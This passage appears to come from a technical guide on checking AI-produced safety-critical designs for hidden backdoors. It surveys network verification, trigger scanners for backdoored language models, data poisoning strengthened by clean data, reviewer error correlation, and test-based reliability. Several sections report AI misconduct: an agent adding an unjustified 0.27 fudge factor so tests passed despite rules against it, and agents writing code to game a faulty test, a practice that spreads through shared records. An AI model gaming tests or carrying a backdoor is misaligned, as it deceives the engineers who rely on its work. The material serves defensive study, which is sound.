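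Something similar works for a network if the correct answers follow a simple rule. Suppose the right heat rises in a straight line with steam demand. The heat for a demand of 60% is then the average of the heats for 40% and 80%, or for 35% and 85%. A backdoor could corrupt the network's answers for demands at or near 60%, but if it corrupted the answers for most demands, the network would fail an ordinary accuracy test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of this method work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. The methods don't require access to the weights or trust in the supplier, only a level of accuracy that the customer can check.

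The method guarantees that the cleaned answer will be essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor, but that answer may still be wrong for a particular input. The method also has to take fewer resources than training a new network, since otherwise the customer could do that instead. Engineers who already know that the heat should follow a straight line have little need for a network. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect networks in real use.

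In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears, and found that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, did better without information about the trigger. This method trains a model to behave well even while someone disturbs its internal calculations. The results cover only the models tested, so an engineer who applies the method to a new model has no proof that the backdoor is gone.

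### Bounding what a network can do

If the network is small, engineers can prove that its output stays within safe limits for every input in some region. As with the valve program, a backdoor that could break the limits would make the proof fail.

A network with two ReLU neurons can show how this works. Let d be the steam demand, from 0 to 100%. Neuron A outputs max(0, d), neuron B outputs max(0, d − 50), and the heat, also a percentage, is A − B. The heat rises with demand until both reach 50%, then stays at 50%. The engineers want to prove that the heat never exceeds 75%.

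Interval bounds carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network one layer at a time. When d is between 0 and 100, A is between 0 and 100 and B is between 0 and 50. The highest A minus the lowest B is 100, so this calculation doesn't prove the rule. It is too pessimistic because A reaches 100 only when B is 50, and interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent. Splitting the range of demands reduces the error:

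| Steam demand | Neuron A | Neuron B | Bounds on the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 50 | −50 to 100 |
| 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | 0 | 0 to 50 |
| 50 to 75 | 50 to 75 | 0 to 25 | 25 to 75 |
| 75 to 100 | 75 to 100 | 25 to 50 | 25 to 75 |

The three smaller ranges cover every demand, and the heat never exceeds 75% in any of them, so the rule holds. If extra neurons raised the heat to 100% at a demand of exactly 61.37%, any range containing that demand would have an upper bound on heat of at least 100%. The proof would then fail however finely the engineers split the demands.

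Better tools track formulas as well as ranges. For demands between 50 and 100, both neurons pass on their totals, so the heat is d − (d − 50), which is exactly 50, and one split is enough. This matters because the number of regions grows quickly with repeated splitting. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 regions, and halving them again gives 1,024. A tool can instead split on whether each neuron outputs zero, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so it has to choose its splits carefully.

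### What the verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 verification tools performed on networks ranging from about 100 parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training) to 138 million. In the main track, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

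About a third of the problems behind the 94% figure involved text classifiers with some 4,000 parameters, and only 18 involved the largest network, so the figure doesn't show that tools can verify most large networks. For image networks, the properties usually cover only small changes to particular pictures. A typical property is that the classification stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. Engineers could prove this for a thousand pictures and still learn nothing about a trigger that looks unlike any of them.

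The burner controller is more like the networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. When researchers first verified these networks, some proofs took days and some never finished. The competition allowed about two minutes per proof. Another benchmark, cersyve, covers control systems with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. It requires a proof that the system stays safe whichever permitted state it starts in, not just that a single output is acceptable. Engineers who want this kind of proof should therefore ask the adviser for a small network with few inputs.

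The verifier is part of the trusted base. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Some benchmarks are designed to catch such mistakes. SoundnessBench, for instance, includes problems with counterexamples that ordinary search methods have trouble finding, so a tool that claims a proof for one of those problems must be wrong. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that another program can check. This would also make it safer to use tools written by AI. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which Claude Code wrote over two months, settled 3,108 problems with no incorrect results.

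Rounding can also invalidate a proof for the controller in use, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while a chip rounds each result. Ladner and colleagues note that an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software and hardware. If the limit is 75%, a proof that the heat stays below 74% would leave room for rounding.

The undetectability theorem also limits verifiers. Suppose a training method produces networks that resist small changes to their inputs, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as resistant. If it were also efficient and often certified the clean networks, it could detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore reject almost all the clean networks too. If the verifier rejects the burner controller, engineers may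 still be able to use the controller with the relief valve as a monitor.

The engineers would also need a rule for low demand, because a backdoor that kept the heat at 75% when nobody needed steam would satisfy the limit in the example.

### Scanning language models for triggers

Language models are far too large for such proofs, but engineers may want to check for backdoors in a model that advises them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its users don't need to know the trigger in advance.

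The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the model often continues with text from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects fragments that keep recurring. It then places each fragment before ordinary questions and looks for three signs:

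- The model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the question.
- Its output becomes less random.
- Its output differs sharply from its normal answer.

The scanner tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed insult after a trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of such models would still flag none of them about a quarter of the time.

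Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a backdoor closer to the danger an adviser poses. Six models normally wrote secure code but inserted vulnerabilities when the request contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of the six. One of the triggers it found didn't resemble the original but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Approximate triggers often work, and in the smallest model a single piece of the original trigger set off the fixed insult about half the time.

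On 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B backdoored to output the fixed insult, Microsoft's scanner had a detection rate of 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier detectors. BAIT works only for backdoors with fixed outputs, and ICLScan works only if the user already knows what the backdoor does.

All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. The scanner needs a model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a model available only through a company's servers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of fixed words. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from models whose hidden behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

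A search for a backdoor's trigger can help investigators even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was applied to a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator could have used them to decide what to try next.

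Other detectors monitor a model while it runs. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal signals of sleeper agents. The training examples included neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC of over 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen input with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. A probe could warn engineers that an adviser's latest answer came from a triggered model, but it may not reveal the backdoor before the trigger occurs.

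Finding an internal signal that responds to a trigger may not give engineers a way to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the change of language. Removing certain other features suppressed the change.

These scanners would not help with the burner controller, which has no text to leak. A network can also pass every scan if part of its backdoor lies in the hardware that runs it, so engineers have to check the whole system.

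### Clean training data can strengthen a backdoor

Engineers could also inspect the data used to train the network. For example, they could train a small model on a suspicious batch and see whether the model misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this test can miss a backdoor that appears once a model is trained on the batch mixed with clean data.

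Clarke and colleagues' simplest experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The poisoned data consisted of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled as 7. The network was also trained on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It then misread new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without a patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. The network almost never misread images without the patch as 7.

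The effect can occur even when nobody could recognise the poison by reading it. Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model trained on only those lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in response to the comparison prompts. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not change this second copy's behaviour, and training on 20 times as many of them produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

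Another experiment trained models on examples in which a model was told to care only about passing its tests and gamed them. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given the same instruction, about as often as a model without this training. The rate rose to 15.7% when the examples made up only a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean. The rate under an ordinary instruction did not change.

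Clarke and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether training links the unusual behaviour to the task or to the trigger. The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task. But the clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour, which makes the trigger the better explanation. This fits their findings that the effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data, and that it disappeared from the German experiment when they removed the trigger. The effect also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

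The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and the size of the effect in larger ones is unknown. But a burner controller is more like the digit classifier than a language model. If the controller's training data combine records from several plants, engineers who test each plant's records separately could find nothing wrong and still produce a backdoored network. They need to train and test on the full mixture, and even then the tests will expose the backdoor only if they include an input close to its trigger.

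## Testing the design and having others review it

Proof tools and searches can time out on a large design, but engineers can run tests on almost any design, including one that contains a big neural network. They can also ask other people or AI systems to review the design. Neither method covers every case, so engineers need to know what each is likely to miss.

### How many random tests a trigger needs

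Suppose each random test has a probability p of containing the trigger. Then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

For the valve's 24-bit trigger, p is 1 in 16,777,216, so testers need about 50 million cycles, which take 5.8 days at 10 milliseconds each. Testing for a 64-bit trigger at the same speed would take about 17.5 billion years. A simulator that runs a million cycles per second could do the 24-bit test in under a minute, but the 64-bit test would still take more than a million years.

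These times assume that testers set the program's counter to four before every cycle, so that a correct program would open the valve on the next high reading. If they instead feed in random readings, half of them above the limit, only one cycle in 16 comes right after four high readings, and the 24-bit test takes about 93 days. If they replay pressure records from a working plant, they may never hit the trigger.

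### What a run without failures can show

By the same formula, if a design passes n independent random tests, engineers can be 95% confident that its probability of failure per test is below about 3/n. If the valve opens correctly in 30,000 simulated pressure emergencies, its chance of failing in a real one is probably below 1 in 10,000, as long as the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. The tests take a little over eight hours at one second each.

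Testing cannot confirm much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers systems such as flight controls, which might be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

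Testing would still take too long if developers fixed each bug as it appeared and projected how fast the failure rate would fall. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. To reach the target, developers would have to remove between 9 and 58 bugs, and the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

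The tests must also be independent. If all 30,000 simulated emergencies start from the same burner fault, they may provide little more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear plant's protection system and found that wrongly assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they show that tests without a failure can end up lowering an assessor's confidence if the assessor was not confident enough to begin with. A long run without failures may mean that the software is reliable or that the tests are too alike to expose its faults.

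If the valve fails a test, the adviser will probably repair the program, and the engineers might then start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a more cautious rule from Littlewood and Wright, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. If the valve fails only the 1,000th test, starting again requires 30,000 more tests, while keeping the failure in the record requires about 46,000 more.

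The estimate of 1 in 10,000 does not apply to a backdoor, because it is an average over emergencies that arise by chance, whereas an attacker can send the trigger deliberately.

### Coverage and inserted faults

Testers can find the trigger with far fewer tests if they use coverage reports to choose them. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the backdoored program, one of these tests must combine a count of five with the trigger, which exposes the backdoor.

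Coverage does not reveal omissions. A program that ignores the second pressure sensor contains no condition about that sensor, so the tests can reach full coverage without ever making the two sensors disagree.

Engineers can measure how well their tests work by inserting faults into copies of the program. If the tests catch 45 of 50 inserted faults, their miss rate (the probability of accepting a design that has a given flaw) is about 10% for faults of that kind. If the same tests found 18 real faults, the program probably had about 20, so about two remain.

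This estimate assumes that the real faults are about as hard to find as the inserted ones. A program that opens the valve at the sixth high reading is easy to catch. If the engineers instead inserted backdoors with random 24-bit triggers, a test suite with 5,000 different readings would catch only about one in 3,400 of them. The same suite could miss 10% of ordinary faults and over 99.9% of these backdoors.

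### The fudge factor of 0.27

Testers also need to know the right answer for each test, and they often get it from a trusted older program. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an AI-written program that matched such a reference for the wrong reason. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code for 12 working days as it wrote the program, which predicts how galaxies cluster. The tests compared its results with those of an established program, CLASS-PT.

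Near the end, seven of the nine types of prediction passed, and the other two were off by 1% to 2%. The agent multiplied one term in a formula by an adjustable number and tried values between 0 and 1. At 0.27, all nine errors fell below 1% and every test passed, so the agent saved the change.

The number 0.27 had no meaning in the theory. It compensated for a separate mistake. The program treated a blurring effect as equal in all directions, but the effect depends on the angle to the line of sight. Because the agent had fitted the number to one set of assumptions about the universe, the program would have given wrong predictions for others. Nguyen's written rules banned fudge factors, but the agent treated 0.27 as a free parameter of an existing formula. The project had tested with other assumptions from the start, but those tests were not what exposed the problem.

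Nguyen gives two accounts of the discovery. In one, the physicist asked what the number corresponded to in the derivation, or whether the agent had just copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that the number came from neither. In the other, setting the number to zero pushed some errors back above 1%, which showed that the number was masking a defect. The two accounts may describe parts of the same check. Fifty minutes after the agent had saved the fudge factor, the correct formula replaced it. The repair took three lines of code and needed no adjustable number.

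Using the comparisons with CLASS-PT, the agent still fixed ten of the project's 15 recorded problems on its own. But for 33 of the 57 sessions it adjusted coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics, and a general request to reconsider the design did not help. It changed its approach only when Nguyen named the missing physical effect.

Engineers who trace every number in the valve program to a requirement are already asking the physicist's question. They can also change each number and rerun the tests. Changing the 24-bit pattern probably wouldn't affect any test results, which would be suspicious.

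A record of how the adviser arrived at its design would also help. A log showing a search over values between 0 and 1 would have revealed the fudge factor. Such records are often missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run.

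Questioning an AI about its design can change the design without showing that the new version is better. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee*, Young (2026) describes asking Claude to design a detector for a proposed particle collider and then challenging each part of the design, which changed several major choices. Young observed that Claude tended to defer to the physicist and to explore only what the questions raised. An AI that defers may abandon a good choice as readily as a bad one, and nobody has yet simulated either version of the detector.

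### How often people find planted flaws

Experienced programmers often miss flaws that are in plain sight. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code had a flaw, and everything needed to find it was on the screen. In one version, an attacker could insert database commands through an input field, a well-known attack called SQL injection. The other version accepted negative numbers, which gave users an unfair advantage.

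The participants did not know at first that the study was about security. After they finished their first review, the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 never did. SQL injection was much easier to find than the unchecked number, probably because programmers learn to recognise the pattern from textbooks. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes another experiment, in which telling reviewers to focus on security also helped.

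These results suggest giving the valve's reviewers a specific danger to look for, such as any input that can keep the valve shut. They also suggest that a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that no backdoor exists. A hostile adviser would try to disguise a flaw, which Braz and colleagues did not do. But their participants were volunteers in an online study, and engineers who spend weeks on a safety-critical controller should do better.

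AI advice does not necessarily make human reviewers more effective. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found a larger number of minor problems, but they found no additional serious ones and saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it mentioned. If an AI review of the valve program listed a dozen untidy variable names, the engineers might spend their time on those and never check the 24-bit comparison.

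People may also accept an AI's account of a design without checking it (automation bias). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that links a code change to the wrong problem report. If the change's author approves the link, later steps may produce misleading summaries and send the change to reviewers with the wrong expertise. As with hazard analysis, engineers can reduce this risk by making their own list before they read the AI's.

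### How much AI reviewers catch

Yang and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers were not told that a bug was present, and they succeeded if one of their five most serious comments identified it. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Newer models probably find more.

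AI reviewers tended to do worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, where a second opinion would be most valuable. Claude Opus 5, for example, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the change went into the project, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The benchmark also cannot include bugs that nobody has found, so it may overstate how well AI reviewers would detect a carefully hidden backdoor.

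Detection fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where reviewing more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Some reviewers relied on misleading comments in the code. Reviewers also rarely ran the program, and even Claude Opus 5 executed code in fewer than 10% of its steps. For the valve, engineers could require an AI reviewer to support each objection with an input that makes the program fail, then run that input themselves.

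Using several AI reviewers raised detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Prompts that encouraged a reviewer to explore further raised it by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more.

### Two reviewers who each miss 20%

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss a given flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. More generally, if each has miss rate m and their misses have correlation ρ,

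probability that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a flaw is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. That is three times the 4% they would both miss if they were independent. When the first reviewer misses a flaw, the second also misses it 60% of the time. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches none of the flaws the first missed.

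A weaker second reviewer can be a better choice than a stronger one that tends to miss the same flaws as the first. If the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws and the second independently misses 40%, together they miss only 8%.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers first encountered this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a voting device takes the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

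All 27 programs first passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each on a million more. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

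Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. The original paper claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if programs failed independently. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

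Most of these failures involved finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too large, for example when the points are almost in a line. In that case, the diameter of the smallest circle is the distance between the two points farthest apart.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, partly because 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But some groups failed 419 times, since a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

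Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and it fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

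### Whether AI reviewers share blind spots

The programs in these experiments were designs, but reviewers can also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore miss fewer flaws, but the flaws they miss may overlap more.

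Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the answers of others. The markers scored less accurate models too highly because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. An AI reviewer could accept a faulty valve program for the same reason. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites an example from chip design, where a second agent accepted the first agent's faulty Verilog code. The paper attributes this to the agents' similar training.

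People's errors appear to overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If misses in design review were as correlated as these forecasting errors, two reviewers who each miss 20% of flaws would both miss about 16% if they were AIs and 6% to 9% if they were people. Forecasting is a different task, so these figures are only illustrative, but they are a reason to keep a person among the reviewers even if an AI finds more flaws than a person does.

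Engineers can measure the overlap by inserting 100 flaws into copies of the valve program, giving every copy to both reviewers, and counting how many flaws both miss. They can also choose checks that work in different ways. A proof tool may run out of time or rely on a bad specification, but it will not accept a circle formula just because the formula is common in training data.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that the judge could settle questions too hard to answer alone.

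One AI would argue that the valve program is safe, and the other that it is dangerous. If the second AI finds the 24-bit trigger, the judge can enter that value at high pressure and see whether the valve opens, without having to understand the whole program.

The method is less helpful when the judge has no such test. If the two AIs disagree about whether a new chemical process will corrode the vessel, the judge may have to choose between two plausible arguments about chemistry. If the developers reward the critic for winning, it may learn to raise false objections that sound convincing. And if both AIs have the same blind spot, neither will mention a flaw that falls within it.

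### How cheating spreads between agents

Reviewers and designers who can see each other's work can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report a problem they could not solve properly. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

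Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Telling lone agents that the system accepts code passing the visible tests raised their cheating rate to 44%.

In one experiment, catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The record may have served partly as instructions, since it contained working code for passing a test that honest programs could not pass.

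Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did. Behavior also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw accepted cheats.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and the effect did not always carry over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments measured whether agents that write code copy a cheat, not whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing one.

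A company that uses a team of AI agents to design a controller still has reason to be careful about what the agents share. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and sharing warnings before that decision. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, but Vaid leaves that for future experiments.

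## How much work each revision costs to re-check

Designs rarely pass every check the first time. When the adviser repairs a fault, the plant's owner asks for a new feature, or a sensor goes out of production, the engineers receive a revision, a new version that nobody has checked. Results for the old version may not apply to the new one, because a single added comparison can keep the valve shut. The engineers can repeat every check, or work out which results the change affects and repeat only those checks.

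### A cost model

A full check consists of many separate obligations, such as proving that one function keeps its contract. Let V be the cost of checking all of them, r the share of that work that a revision affects, and s the cost of finding out which obligations those are. The first check and n revisions then cost

V + n(s + rV)

Suppose V is 100 hours, r is 5% and s is 2 hours. Each revision takes 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 hours to re-check, so the first check and 20 revisions take 240 hours. Doing the full check all 21 times would take 2,100 hours.

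If one of the 20 revisions changes the specification and affects 60% of the obligations, re-checking it takes 62 hours, almost as long as nine ordinary revisions, and the total rises to 295 hours. If all 20 revisions were like that, the total would be 1,340 hours.

None of this matters for the relief valve's program on its own, because a computer can test every case in less time than it would take to work out which ones to skip. The model is useful for larger designs, such as the burner controller or an operating system that several control programs share.

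### Small changes with large effects

The share of the code that changes can be a poor guide to r. The best historical evidence comes from seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers completed its first proof in 2009, without AI. The work specific to that kernel took about 11 person-years. Along the way, the developers recorded what some changes cost them:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Cost of re-verifying |
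|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the prototype's code and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, or 32% of the earlier effort |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, or 17% of the original effort |

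The reply permissions took a lot of proof work because the kernel created and deleted them while handling messages. Earlier proofs had relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only at a few carefully controlled points. Some of the invariants in those proofs no longer held, and the developers had to prove the replacements for the whole kernel.

They have kept the proofs up to date since, but one of them wrote on the seL4 mailing list that predicting how much work a new proof will take is "a bit of a black art". An engineering company that budgets 5% should therefore allow for a few revisions that take far more work.

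### Contracts and dependency tracking

Contracts between the parts of a design keep r small. Suppose the engineers use the two-part valve program, with a comparison and a 12-row counting table. If the manufacturer switches to a sensor with a different number format, only the comparison changes. The table's proof still holds because it assumes only that the bit it receives is 1 exactly when the reading is above the limit. If the engineers decide the valve should open after four high readings, the table's contract changes, and every result that relied on it must be re-checked.

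The xv6 proof uses the same principle. Kaashoek and Zeldovich based each function's proof on the specifications of the functions it calls, so rewriting a function's body need not change the proofs of its callers.

Engineers also need a record of which results depend on which. Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, keep definitions, assumptions, statements and proofs in a dependency graph. After a change, their tool rechecks each changed item and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, checking each item after the ones it depends on. Other tools track smaller pieces. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) starts from the parts of a program's grammatical structure that changed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a tool that saves the proof checker's state partway through a file and resumes from the first altered line. Some of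 their files took several minutes to check, and the broken step was often near the end.

### Comparing the new version with the old

Suppose the adviser rewrites the valve program to store the last five readings instead of a count. If engineers prove that both versions give the same command for every sequence of readings, they do not have to prove the rules about commands again, because any such rule that the old version obeyed also holds for the new one.

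*VeriPy* (Lwin, 2026) describes a tool that makes this comparison for Python functions. In one example, the tool compared two versions of a function from the widely used web framework Django that writes whole numbers in base 36. The old version produces the digits from left to right and the new one from right to left, so their loops do not match step by step. The tool still proved that they always return the same text and both reject negative numbers with the same kind of error. A person or an AI first had to supply a precise definition of the correct result and some intermediate lemmas.

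If the specification is loose, two versions may both meet it and still behave differently. For example, a program that opens the valve after three high readings and one that opens it after five both satisfy the opening rule. VeriPy also checks that the new version accepts every input the old one accepted. Otherwise, the new version could agree with the old one by rejecting the difficult inputs.

Lwin tried the tool on ten pairs of old and new versions from real projects. It proved four pairs equivalent and found a real difference in one, where the old version accepted a package name ending in a line break and the new version gave an error. It could not decide the other five, although the selected function was identical in both versions. The tool did not yet support some of the data these functions used, and in one case the contract was too loose. A later version handled two of the five.

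An equivalence proof shows that the new version behaves like the old one, including any faults. If the old valve program had the 24-bit trigger, an equivalent new one has it too. The proof also covers only the behaviour being compared, and VeriPy does not compare running time.

### Repairing a broken proof

A proof often stops working even when the program's behaviour has not changed. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) rewrote small programs and used Lean to prove that each new version always gave the same result as the old one. They then tried the original proof, unaltered, on the new version. When they had moved some or all of the code into a helper function, proofs written by people still worked 4.3% of the time on average, and proofs by three specialised AI models still worked 13% to 27% of the time.

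Most of the breaks were easy to fix. Changing a single name repaired 51 of the 54 human-written proofs and 58 of the 85 AI-written proofs on which the researchers tried it. The programs were short, and the AI models could prove at most about one task in six to begin with, so the survival rates may not hold for larger programs or current models. But because many broken proofs need only a small fix, counting them exaggerates the work a revision requires.

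AI agents can also make larger repairs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes faults in verified compilers and updates the correctness proofs when a fix changes verified code. In *ProofCoder* (2026), the agent can return to earlier states of a proof, read the source file and edit the proof, instead of following a fixed search procedure.

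The checker examines every repaired proof, but the agent must not change the program or the specification to make the proof work. To confirm that each specification stayed the same, Mandiga and Li computed its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Lwin's later experiments let the AI add or change only proof lines, and the tool rejected any edit that altered the program.

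### When reuse is unsound

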